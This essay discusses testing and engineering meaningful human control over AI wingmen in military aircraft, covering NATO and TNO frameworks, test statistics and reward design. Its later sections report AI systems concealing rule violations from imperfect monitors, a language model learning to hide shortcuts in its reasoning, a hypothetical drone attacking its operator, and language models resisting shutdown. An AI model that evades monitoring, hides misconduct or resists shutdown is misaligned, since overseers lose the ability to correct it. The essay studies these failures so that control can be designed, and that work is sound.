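For *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, put soldiers in a simulated mission. They define meaningful human control as people making every decision that affects human values, though a machine may carry out a decision that a person has already made.

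A guided torpedo clearly meets this definition, because a person chose its target before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship is a harder case. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave experts to judge whether such a machine has some freedom to interpret its orders. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a wingman with orders to attack any bomber in an area has that freedom, and so about whether it meets the definition.

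The method has three phases, which a project repeats as the design improves. In the analysis phase, the team works out what the machine can sense and how it plans, then asks who makes moral decisions, when, with what information and under what time pressure. The team also writes scenarios with military experts, including some where things go wrong, and looks for moments when values conflict.

During design, the team can restrict where the machine operates or divide the work differently between people and machines. In one arrangement, the machine works alone until a person notices a moral problem and takes over. In another, a person makes the moral decisions before the mission and the machine follows them. A third adds a final human decision just before the machine acts. A pilot who approves an attack at 60 kilometres and can still cancel it before launch is using something close to the third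 arrangement.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also describe a machine that detects moral problems itself and refers them to a person. This would not catch the most worrying mistake in air combat, because software that has labelled an airliner as a bomber would not detect a problem to refer.

Three laboratory measures have been proposed for the evaluation phase. The first is whether people feel in control, assessed through questionnaires and interviews. The second, "moral ability", is whether the decision maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. The third is whether team members, asked afterwards, found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

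In the trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill in virtual reality and worked with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot in a fictional town after an explosion. Several said that control was important but should not mean more work, such as having to approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when they could not see the robot and did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot they could see was friendly. Van Diggelen and colleagues turned these comments into requirements for the next version.

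This was an early design exercise, and it produced comments instead of scores. It also shows little about whether the soldiers could have stopped the robot in time, since a person can feel in control just because nothing has gone wrong yet. But the complaint about losing sight of the robot is relevant to fighter pilots, whose wingmen may be out of sight for most of a long-range engagement.

The trials published in 2025 and 2026 by Scielzo and Lin, Smith and Schnell, and Kahn and colleagues measured other parts of human control. A test team could borrow their methods, but it would also have to check whether the person who spotted a mistake could have prevented the launch.

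The permission requests in the Eglin tests provide most of the set-up needed to measure human control. If the Air Force logged the refusals, it may already have some of the data.

### NATO's blank spaces

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describe how NATO researchers tried to turn human control into requirements a buyer could put in a contract. An early NATO team identified six dimensions of human control, and a later group drafted example requirements for each. One draft requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with a measurable value and then test it, probably with users in a simulator or a live exercise.

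| Dimension of human control | What a project has to decide | What a wingman test could record |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Which options the person needs | Whether the pilot can refuse, delay, pick another target or send the aircraft home |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Which functions are enough | Share of stop orders that take effect before launch |
| Time to decide | How many seconds | Time between a request and the last moment when a refusal still works |
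| Understanding of the situation | How accurate it must be | Share of planted wrong targets that the pilot rejects |
| Understanding of the system | How accurate it must be | Whether the pilot knows the wingman's current mode and its reasons for a label |
| Ability to predict behaviour | How accurate it must be | Share of the wingman's next actions that the pilot predicts |

The blanks are sensible, since a ship's gun and a fighter need different numbers. But they also let a supplier and a buyer agree on a number that the aircraft already meets. Boardman and McNeish mention the risk of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy and that person has little or no real influence. A two-second limit that nobody had tested with tired pilots could easily lead to this.

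The NATO task group's report, published in January 2026, lists 17 possible methods, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that they range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, and that the group hopes they will form the basis for more research. A project that wants to test a wingman still has to choose among these methods and set its own pass marks.

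None of the six dimensions in NATO's list covers who is accountable for the result. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides control into awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. A test team using NATO's list would have to add accountability from another source, such as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' fourth property.

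### Stop orders

A stop order works if it takes effect before the weapon leaves the aircraft. To measure this, testers could give pilots a reason to cancel an attack, such as a radio call that the target is an airliner, and record when the call came, when the pilot gave the order and when the wingman broke off. The delay before the order depends on the pilot, and the delay after it depends on the data link and the aircraft. Subtracting the total delay from the time between the call and when the weapon would have been released gives the intervention margin for each run.

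Testers should divide the number of stop orders that worked by the number of occasions when someone should have ordered a stop, and they have to define those occasions before the test begins. Dividing by the number of orders given would leave out occasions when nobody gave one, such as the battle watch captain's silence in the Gettysburg case.

### Planted wrong targets

Testers can also plant requests to attack the wrong aircraft and count how many the pilot rejects. They need to count how many valid requests the pilot rejects too, because a pilot who refuses everything would reject every wrong target but would be useless in a fight and would exercise little judgment.

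The result depends heavily on which mistakes the testers plant. If the display labels a track "bomber" but also shows it following an airline route, an attentive pilot can catch the error. If every source shows the same wrong identification, even an excellent pilot will probably approve the shot. Testers should report these cases separately, because a low score in the first suggests a problem with the pilot, the training or the display, while in the second it suggests that the pilot lacked the information needed to catch the error.

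Pilots in a test also expect errors. If half the requests are wrong, they will check each one carefully. In service, they might see hundreds of correct requests before a wrong one, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. A realistic test would need many more requests. If one in every 200 were wrong, a team would need 20,000 requests to observe how pilots respond to 100 wrong ones.

### Predicting the wingman's next action

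*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) links higher situational awareness to better performance and fewer errors. Testers commonly measure situational awareness by freezing a simulation and asking the operator questions. For an AI wingman, they could ask what the aircraft will do in the next ten seconds.

A high score can mean little if the aircraft usually does the same thing. Suppose the wingman stays on its route in 90% of the frozen moments. Then a pilot who always predicts this scores 90% without understanding anything about the aircraft. A pilot who scores 95% has closed half the gap between that baseline and a perfect score: (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5.

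It would be better to freeze the simulation when the answer matters, for example just before the wingman requests a shot or just after it loses its link. A 2022 study by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory recommends scenario-based tests for technology that affects pilots' decisions in the Army's future helicopters. The same approach would work for fighters.

Commanders, as well as pilots, should take this test. If people set limits before a mission, as Devitt and Wood suggest, the person who wrote them is the one who needs to predict the wingman's behaviour. Testers could show a commander twenty situations, ask what the wingman should do and what it will do in each, then run the software. A wrong answer to the second question means the commander misunderstood the system. If the two answers differ, the commander knows that the limits do not express his or her intent.

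This would also be a fair test of the "meaningful human command" that Hepworth and colleagues propose. If the subordinate is a machine, someone should check that it acts on its commander's intent when circumstances change.

A pilot may correctly predict that the AI wingman is about to do something terrible but be unable to prevent it. The test results also apply only to the software tested, which the Air Force may later replace.

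### One person with both understanding and authority

After each simulated attack, testers could ask whether at least one identifiable person both understood what the system was doing and had the authority to stop it. They should test that person's understanding before revealing the result, because almost everyone can understand a mistake after learning of it. For example, an attack would fail the test if an engineer knew that the software confused transports with bombers, but only the pilot, who did not know this, could cancel the launch.

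An organisation could pass this test merely by appointing someone to be responsible. Boardman and McNeish, like Van Diggelen and colleagues, borrow Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a badly designed system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property helps prevent this by requiring that the appointed person also had enough time and the right tools.

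A coalition could pass the test without having settled whose decision counts. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines two NATO allies operating the same chain of sensors and weapons with different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action. A British controller and an American pilot might each understand an attack and have authority under their own country's rules, but one might permit it and the other might not. Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. That would at least expose the disagreement before a decision was needed.

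### What 300 successful stop orders prove

Suppose, as an illustration, that testers give 300 stop orders and all of them take effect in time. The failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

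If testers run 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

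These figures depend on the trials being independent. If ten pilots give 30 orders each, each pilot's results are probably related, since one may have misunderstood the controls and another may be unusually quick. In the extreme case, where each pilot either always succeeds or always fails, the test contains only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test. Three hundred orders over a clear data link provide no evidence about a jammed one. A team could spread the trials over ten conditions, such as different distances, levels of jamming and numbers of wingmen, but each condition would then have only 30 trials and an upper bound of about 9.5%. Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can control each system individually and still lose control when several systems work together, so 300 successes with one wingman would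 not show that people can control four.

Testers can collect thousands of results cheaply in a simulator, but the simulated data link behaves the way its programmers think the real one does. Testers would need enough live flights to check that the simulated delays match the real ones. After a major software update, they would have to decide which of the old results are still valid.

### Why an average can hide a missing condition

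Imagine a wingman with three scores. Stop orders take effect in time in 0.99 of cases, the pilot predicts its next action in 0.95, and the pilot rejects 0.30 of the planted wrong targets. These numbers are also only illustrative. Their average is

(0.99 + 0.95 + 0.30) / 3 ≈ 0.75,

while the weakest score is 0.30. A different wingman with scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74 would have exactly the same average, although its pilot would catch more than twice as many wrong targets.

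The average is misleading because the scores are not interchangeable. To prevent a wrong attack, the pilot has to notice the mistake and the order to stop has to work. If the two are independent, the pilot of the first wingman would notice 300 out of 1,000 wrong targets and stop about 297 of the attacks. Raising the reliability of stop orders from 0.99 to 1.00 would prevent 3 more attacks, while raising the rejection rate from 0.30 to 0.31 would prevent about 10 more, even though both changes have the same effect on the average.

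An aircraft whose pilot never rejected a wrong target would still have an average of about 0.65. By Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' reasoning, a system that completely lacks a necessary property is not under meaningful human control, however well it scores on the others.

Multiplying the scores deals with this extreme case, since a single zero makes the product zero. For the first wingman the product is about 0.28, close to its weakest score. But multiplication makes sense only if the scores describe steps that all have to succeed, and a person can sometimes stop an attack without predicting the aircraft's next turn.

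### A single score or separate thresholds

A single score for each program would make it easier for the Air Force to rank programs when choosing its main supplier of mission software. It would also show whether an update had improved human control overall. To set the score's weights, officials would have to say openly how much one kind of failure matters compared with another, which they might otherwise decide privately.

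Separate thresholds are cruder in some ways. If the pass mark for stop orders is 0.95, a system that scores 0.949 fails and one that scores 0.951 passes, even though the difference is almost certainly noise. A supplier whose system has passed also has little reason to improve it. And an aircraft that narrowly misses one threshold may be safer than one that barely meets them all.

Setting a separate threshold for each measure prevents a supplier from using a faster data link to make up for a pilot who approves everything. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who looked for general ways to measure teams of people and robots, thought it unlikely that any one metric or set of metrics would suffice. Another option is to report only the weakest score, but this requires the scores to be comparable. For example, a 5% failure rate for stop orders may kill people, while a 5% error rate in predicting turns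 may not matter at all.

A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold for each measure in its own units and use a combined score only to compare systems that meet every threshold. For stop orders, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate, should be below the threshold, so that a supplier can't pass by running very few trials.

Evaluations that focus on performance can neglect other aspects of control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) distinguishes "effective" control, which helps a mission succeed, from meaningful control, which concerns law and ethics, and warns that concentrating only on efficiency and performance may erode meaningful control. For example, a squadron that cut approval time from 15 seconds to 3 would look more effective, but its pilots might have stopped checking the targets.

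### Can anyone score responsibility?

Some people would object to measuring human control at all, because responsibility depends on what a particular person knew, intended and could reasonably have done. A court would not convict or acquit a pilot because the wingman had scored 0.75. Van Diggelen and colleagues lend this objection some support. They describe meaningful human control as emerging from interactions among many people and machines over time, and say that no simple checklist can capture the process of designing for it.

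Researchers have used information theory to estimate one part of human control, how much a person contributed causally to an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention this work and note that it relies on simplifying assumptions. The basic idea is to measure how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the software's recommendation is known. If a pilot approves every request, no uncertainty remains, so the pilot's estimated contribution is zero.

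Measuring how much a pilot contributes to decisions is useful, but a low contribution can itself be a reason for blame. A pilot who approves every request out of laziness may be very much to blame precisely because they contributed nothing, while one who does the same because each request leaves one second to answer may not be. The number is the same in both cases, so someone still has to look at the circumstances to judge blame.

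The objection is right about responsibility itself, but the tests measure conditions that make it fair to hold someone responsible. They are better at showing that these conditions are absent than that they are present. If pilots in a good simulator reject almost none of the wrong targets they could have caught, the air force cannot honestly call their approval a safeguard. A rejection rate near 100 percent would be encouraging, but it would be evidence only about those pilots in that simulator.

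A good result could also be used against the people it is supposed to protect. If an AI wingman shot down an airliner, an air force could point out that the system had passed every threshold and conclude that the pilot must have been careless. To answer that, the pilot would need the records from that flight, including what the display showed and how many seconds were left to act.

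## Whether human control can be written into the aircraft's evaluation function

If testers can count how often an AI wingman obeys its pilot, engineers could use the same count to train it. The software would gain points for waiting for permission and lose points for firing without it. Published research on air combat shows little sign that anyone has tried this, and work on other kinds of AI suggests it could go wrong in several ways.

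### What published reward functions contain

The simulator in the 2020 AlphaDogfight contest scored programs on how much damage they did. A program did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the program that finished second and give the damage per second as

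D = (3000 − d) / 2500,

where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet, from 500 to 3,000.

A program that has just started training rarely gets its opponent into the cone, so it receives almost no feedback. Engineers often add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, a technique called reward shaping. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the contest, warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour designers did not intend. They trained their own program on easier fights first.

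Pope and colleagues used shaping heavily. Their program gained points for getting behind its opponent, closing in and lining up its gun. It lost points for flying too low, overshooting, or letting the opponent line up a shot. They trained three policies, two of them without the term for being behind the opponent. Those two learned to attack from every side, including head on, although no term specifically rewarded that.

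The size of each term also matters. A program lost the fight if it went below 1,000 feet, so Pope and colleagues subtracted up to 4 points at each step for flying low. Their formula gives a penalty of almost 4 points at 1,200 feet. But the part of the program that switched between policies could earn 5 points for having its opponent in its sights, so a low shot still gained about 1 point. This probably did little harm in a contest where going below 1,000 feet ended the fight. If the penalty had been for firing without permission, the program would still have gained points by breaking the rule to take a good shot.

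Rules became more important when DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved the dogfights to real aircraft. The Pentagon said the team developed ways to train and test compliance with safety requirements and "ethical requirements including combat training rules" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2024). Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* mentions strict criteria for breaking off a fight, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. No reward function from these flights appears to be public, so it is unclear how much of the compliance came from penalties in training.

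Papers from 2025 and 2026 use similar terms. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), an aircraft gains 200 points for shooting down an enemy and loses 200 for crashing or being hit by an enemy missile. It loses at most 1 point at a time for flying dangerously low or slow. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and subtracts 1,000 for defeat, with further terms for position and incoming missiles. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone for approaching its destination and penalises it for entering an enemy's detection range. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), aircraft on the same side share the rewards for wins and kills, and they learned to concentrate their fire without a direct reward for cooperation.

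Some designers deliberately make a penalty outweigh the reward for success. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary of the combat area should finish with a negative score. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) limits the reward for closing on a target to 1 and gives the penalties for losing sight of the target or nearly stalling a weight greater than 1. An engineer could penalise unauthorised shots in the same way.

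However, these papers describe no term for obeying a person. The nearest is in Sun and Tan's simulator, which can subtract points for launching a missile and for duplicate launches. This discourages waste, but the penalty is the same whether or not a person authorised the launch. The aircraft in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics* have a "commander", but it is another learned policy.

Armed forces may use different reward functions and keep them secret. The software at Eglin requests permission before each simulated shot, but this behavior could come from its training or from separate code that requires it.

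### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

A well-known story describes what might happen if a drone earned points for destroying targets but none for obeying. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023. In the story, the drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to give final approval. According to PolitiFact's summary, the drone attacked the operator for refusing permission because its training had reinforced destroying the sites. DefenseScoop (2023) reports Hamilton as saying that after the drone was trained not to attack the operator, it started destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

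None of this happened, even in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's correction of 2 June 2023, which says that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how real software behaves.

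The thought experiment depends on an unusually detailed simulator. A program could learn to attack the tower only if the simulator contained a tower, let the program fire at it, and cut off the operator's orders when the tower fell. The program would also have to try attacking the tower during training. Most of the simulators used in the published papers probably have none of these features.

A program could learn to avoid orders to stop without having any concept of an operator. Suppose hills in a simulator sometimes block the data link, so that these orders do not arrive. A program that earned points only for kills would score higher on routes behind the hills, and training would push it towards those routes. Engineers who noticed could penalise flying behind hills, but the program might then learn to stay at the edge of radio range.

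### Penalties and constraints

Engineers can discourage unauthorised shots in two main ways. With a penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[R] − λE[V],

where R is the reward for the mission, V is the number of violations, λ is the penalty for each one, and E stands for the expected value. With a constraint, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[R], subject to E[V] ≤ k,

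where k is the largest acceptable average number of violations per mission.

Engineers can set a fixed penalty for each violation and let training determine how many violations are worth the penalty. They can instead use a constraint, which limits the number of violations, and the training method then typically raises the penalty until the software stays within that limit.

Engineers can easily set λ, the penalty for a recorded unauthorised shot, too low. Suppose winning a mission is worth 100 points and an unauthorised shot raises the chance of winning by 0.3, so the shot is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 points. If the simulator registers only half of all violations, the expected penalty is 0.5λ, so λ must exceed 60 to deter the shot. If λ were 50, the expected penalty would be only 25 points, and the software would still score higher by firing.

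The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward function. If an engineer raised the value of winning to 1,000 points, the penalty would have to exceed 600. If the engineer forgot to raise it, unauthorised shots would again increase the aircraft's score.

A constraint on the average rate of violations avoids this mistake because engineers do not have to set the penalty by hand. But it still depends on which violations the simulator detects. If the simulator misses half of them, software that appears to commit one per thousand missions actually commits two. A limit on the average also guarantees little about any particular mission. The software could wait for permission whenever the pilot answers quickly, and commit all its allowed violations when an enemy jams the link.

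Engineers can also impose limits during flight instead of during training. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system on the X-62A that keeps the aircraft within set limits. In September 2024 it passed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The system worked regardless of the pilot's intent, so it should also work on software with a badly designed reward. A release gate applies this idea to weapons by using a separate mechanism to block firing without human consent.

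### Violations that the simulator misses

A detection rate of one half may not be too pessimistic, because some violations are harder to define than a shot fired without permission, which a simulator can easily record perfectly. Suppose the software gains points for every approved attack. If busy pilots approve more requests, the software may learn to request approval while the pilot is dodging a missile. The record would contain an approval for every shot, and someone would have to judge whether the pilot had a fair chance to refuse.

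Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses what happens when some violations are easier to detect than others. In Hochberg's model, software can cheat openly or in a concealed way, where "concealed" simply means that a monitor detects it less often, whatever the reason. If detected cheating forfeits its reward, concealment pays better than open cheating when

d₁ − d₂ > c,

where d₁ is the chance that the monitor detects open cheating, d₂ is the chance that it detects concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment as a share of the reward.

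The same logic applies to the wingman. Suppose the simulator detects half of open violations but only a tenth of concealed ones, and concealing a violation lowers the score by 5 points. With a penalty of 70, an open violation is worth 30 − 35 = −5 points, so the software stops committing them. A concealed violation is still worth 30 − 7 − 5 = 18 points. Recorded violations would fall, and engineers might think they had fixed the problem.

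Raising the penalty above 250 points would make concealed violations unprofitable too. But a very large penalty could discourage authorised shots if the simulator sometimes flags them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5% of authorised shots and the penalty were 1,000 points, each authorised shot would lose an average of 50 points to false alarms and gain only 30, so the software would learn not to fire at all.

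Hochberg finds that a penalty works well on tasks the software is confident it can do honestly, because honest work then scores higher than concealed cheating, but works badly on tasks with no honest solution. For a wingman, the equivalent of such a task is an attack for which permission will never arrive because the pilot has refused or an enemy is jamming the link. A penalty would therefore be least reliable in the cases where human control matters most.

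In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers AI agents that earn rewards for a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking rules. Baum concludes that training can lead these agents to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence about what people want, and that more training may make them better at avoiding the monitor. Baum also warns that agents may follow the rules only in situations that resemble safety training. If engineers practised stop orders in only a few special scenarios, a wingman might obey stop orders only in those scenarios.

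A training run at Google provides some evidence from a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

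Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the written reasoning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though both runs provide limited evidence. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model.

The result applies only partly to air combat. The programs in the published papers output headings, speeds and decisions to fire, but no written reasoning that training could teach them to conceal. Google's case would apply more directly to a wingman that used a language model to explain its target labels to the pilot. If engineers penalised explanations that led pilots to refuse, the model might learn to omit its uncertainty about the labels.

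Penalising a sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign and leave the misbehaviour, even in programs that do not use language. Hochberg describes an experiment in which a researcher, Ofria, eliminated self-copying programs that copied themselves faster than their parents did. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it ran. A combat program could likewise learn to distinguish monitored flights from unmonitored ones, if its inputs reveal the difference.

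Hochberg's analysis also suggests that removing the benefit of firing without permission would be better than penalising it. A simulator could make every unauthorised missile disappear before it hit anything, so the shot would gain nothing even if no monitor noticed it. This would not stop the software from requesting permission at bad moments, because the simulator would still count the approved shots as authorised.

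Another option is to reward the software for reporting when it cannot complete a task within the rules. A wingman could earn points for breaking off an attack and reporting that it had not received permission. Engineers would have to check some of these reports, or the software might send one whenever an attack looked difficult.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when software that faces no penalty for disobedience would still do better by letting a person overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot does not know U but tries to maximise it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person decide.

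Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows an action of value U with probability π(U), waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the person is a perfect judge, who allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0. So Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's estimate gives U some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative.

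Suppose a wingman's target has a 0.8 probability of being an enemy, in which case attacking is worth +10, and a 0.2 probability of being an airliner, in which case attacking is worth −30. The table adds a fixed error rate for the pilot and a penalty for waiting, neither of which is in the original model.

| What the wingman does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
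| Asks a pilot who is always right | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Asks a pilot who is wrong a fifth of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 | 5.2 |
| Asks the same pilot when waiting costs 4 | 5.2 − 4 | 1.2 |
| Asks a pilot who approves everything | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |

If the pilot is fallible but there is no delay, the wingman still does better by asking. With a 4-point penalty for waiting, asking is worth less than attacking alone, so software that maximised this value would not ask. The two options are worth the same when the penalty is 3.2 points.

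Automation bias has the same effect. If it leads the pilot to approve every request, asking has the same value as not asking, so even a tiny penalty for waiting would make the wingman attack without asking.

The wingman's confidence also affects whether asking the pilot is worthwhile. If the wingman were 99% sure that the target was an enemy, attacking alone would be worth 9.6 points. Asking the pilot, who is wrong a fifth of the time, would be worth about 7.9, even with no delay. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result that an overly certain robot has less incentive to defer to a person it knows to be irrational. The confidence may also be misplaced, as when a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile.

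Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, with people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person's decisions depend more strongly on what the action is worth. The assumption that people are more careful when the stakes are high is plausible for an office worker with time to think, but doubtful for a pilot under fire.

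Engineers could try to make a wingman defer by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model gets information only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

The game also assumes a robot that allows for error in its estimate of U, whereas the published combat programs treat their reward functions as given. Engineers could imitate the game by adding a simulated pilot who sometimes knows that a target is an airliner, and by heavily penalizing the software for hitting one. The software might then learn that consulting the pilot increases its reward. But it would learn to rely on the simulated pilot, and if real pilots were slower or less accurate, it would consult them on the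 false assumption that they perform as well.

An air force that has promised human approval faces a deeper difficulty. In the case with the delay, the wingman that attacks alone is working correctly, because its choice has the higher expected value. The air force still wants it to wait, partly so that a person is responsible for the attack. Engineers could make waiting score higher in this case by adding a bonus of more than 0.8 points, but they would again have to guess how large the bonus must be for every other case.

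### Interruptibility and corrigibility

Stop orders can also distort training. If pilots in a simulator often call off attacks near a border, the software loses a chance to score each time, so it may learn to attack before the order arrives.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016, calling it safe interruptibility. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, they treat a stop order as an interruption that forces the software to follow a different policy for a while. "Off-policy" training methods can learn about one policy from data that another produced. If the interruptions meet certain conditions, including limits on their frequency, some of these methods still find the policy that would have been best without interruptions. Pope and colleagues used an off-policy method for their dogfighting program, but that alone does not meet the conditions on interruptions.

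Safe interruptibility removes a reason for the software to avoid stop orders, but it also prevents the software from learning from them. A wingman trained this way would keep proposing attacks near the border, and the pilot would have to keep refusing them. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the software treats a refusal as evidence that the attack was a bad idea.

Corrigibility is a broader goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as the system changes. A corrigible wingman might climb to restore a blocked data link. If it handed part of its task to another drone, it would also pass on any order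 to stop.

Soares and colleagues explored making agents indifferent to shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent wingman would have no reason to avoid its pilot's orders, but also none to climb over a hill to receive them.

Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button. Thorstad objects that a request can change what an agent prefers. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it when Thorstad asks.

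This reply is fair for agents that care about what people want, and Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe rather than discussing weapon design. But the published combat programs learned from rewards for kills, position and survival, and a pilot's order changes none of these rewards. If their simulators gave them a way to avoid orders, Thornley's theorem would probably describe them better than the example of the dog does.

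Thorstad also discusses 2026 work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents not to care how long they keep running. The agents collect coins on a grid and can make the game longer by moving onto a particular square. Their training encourages them to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, and to end up with each possible length of game equally often. The measure of neutrality is

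−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l, and the sum covers all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 when each has a probability of one half. The agents learned to score close to the maximum on neutrality and on collecting coins in the time available.

Thorstad's main criticism is that neutrality reduces performance. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10, an agent that always prolongs the game collects 10 coins, but a neutral agent averages 5.5. The gap grows without limit as the long game offers more coins.

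Combat aircraft would raise two further problems. An enemy missile ends a wingman's run just as a shutdown does, so a wingman that was neutral about how long it kept running might not try to evade the missile. This neutrality would also give it no particular reason to obey an order to cancel an attack, because the order does not shut the wingman down; it still has to fly home.

Tests on language models suggest that clear instructions can reduce resistance to being shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading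 models by explaining more clearly how they should shut down.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded tasks to test whether agents comply. Agents that did not comply gave reasons such as the importance of the task and doubts about whether the request was authorized. Testers could insert abort orders into recorded air engagements in the same way. Some doubt about authority would be useful in an AI wingman, because an enemy could send a false order. However, a secure code could authenticate orders without relying on the learned software's judgment.

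If a combat program takes in only positions and speeds, an order cannot affect it, however clearly worded. Engineers would have to add orders to the program's inputs and train it to respond to them.

### Ethical goal functions

In all these methods, engineers decide what counts as a good result. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester want society to make that decision. Under their proposal, lawmakers or other representatives would specify an "ethical goal function", an explicit statement of what an AI system should value, and engineers would be responsible for how well the system pursues it. They also think that, besides outcomes, the function should take account of context, including who acts, what they do and whom they affect.

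An ethical goal function would fix a basic weakness of the published reward functions. *Light Aircraft Game* would award a wingman 200 points for destroying a bomber, whether or not it had permission. An ethical goal function could score the two shots very differently. It would also make the choice of weights public, whereas researchers now choose them mainly to make training work.

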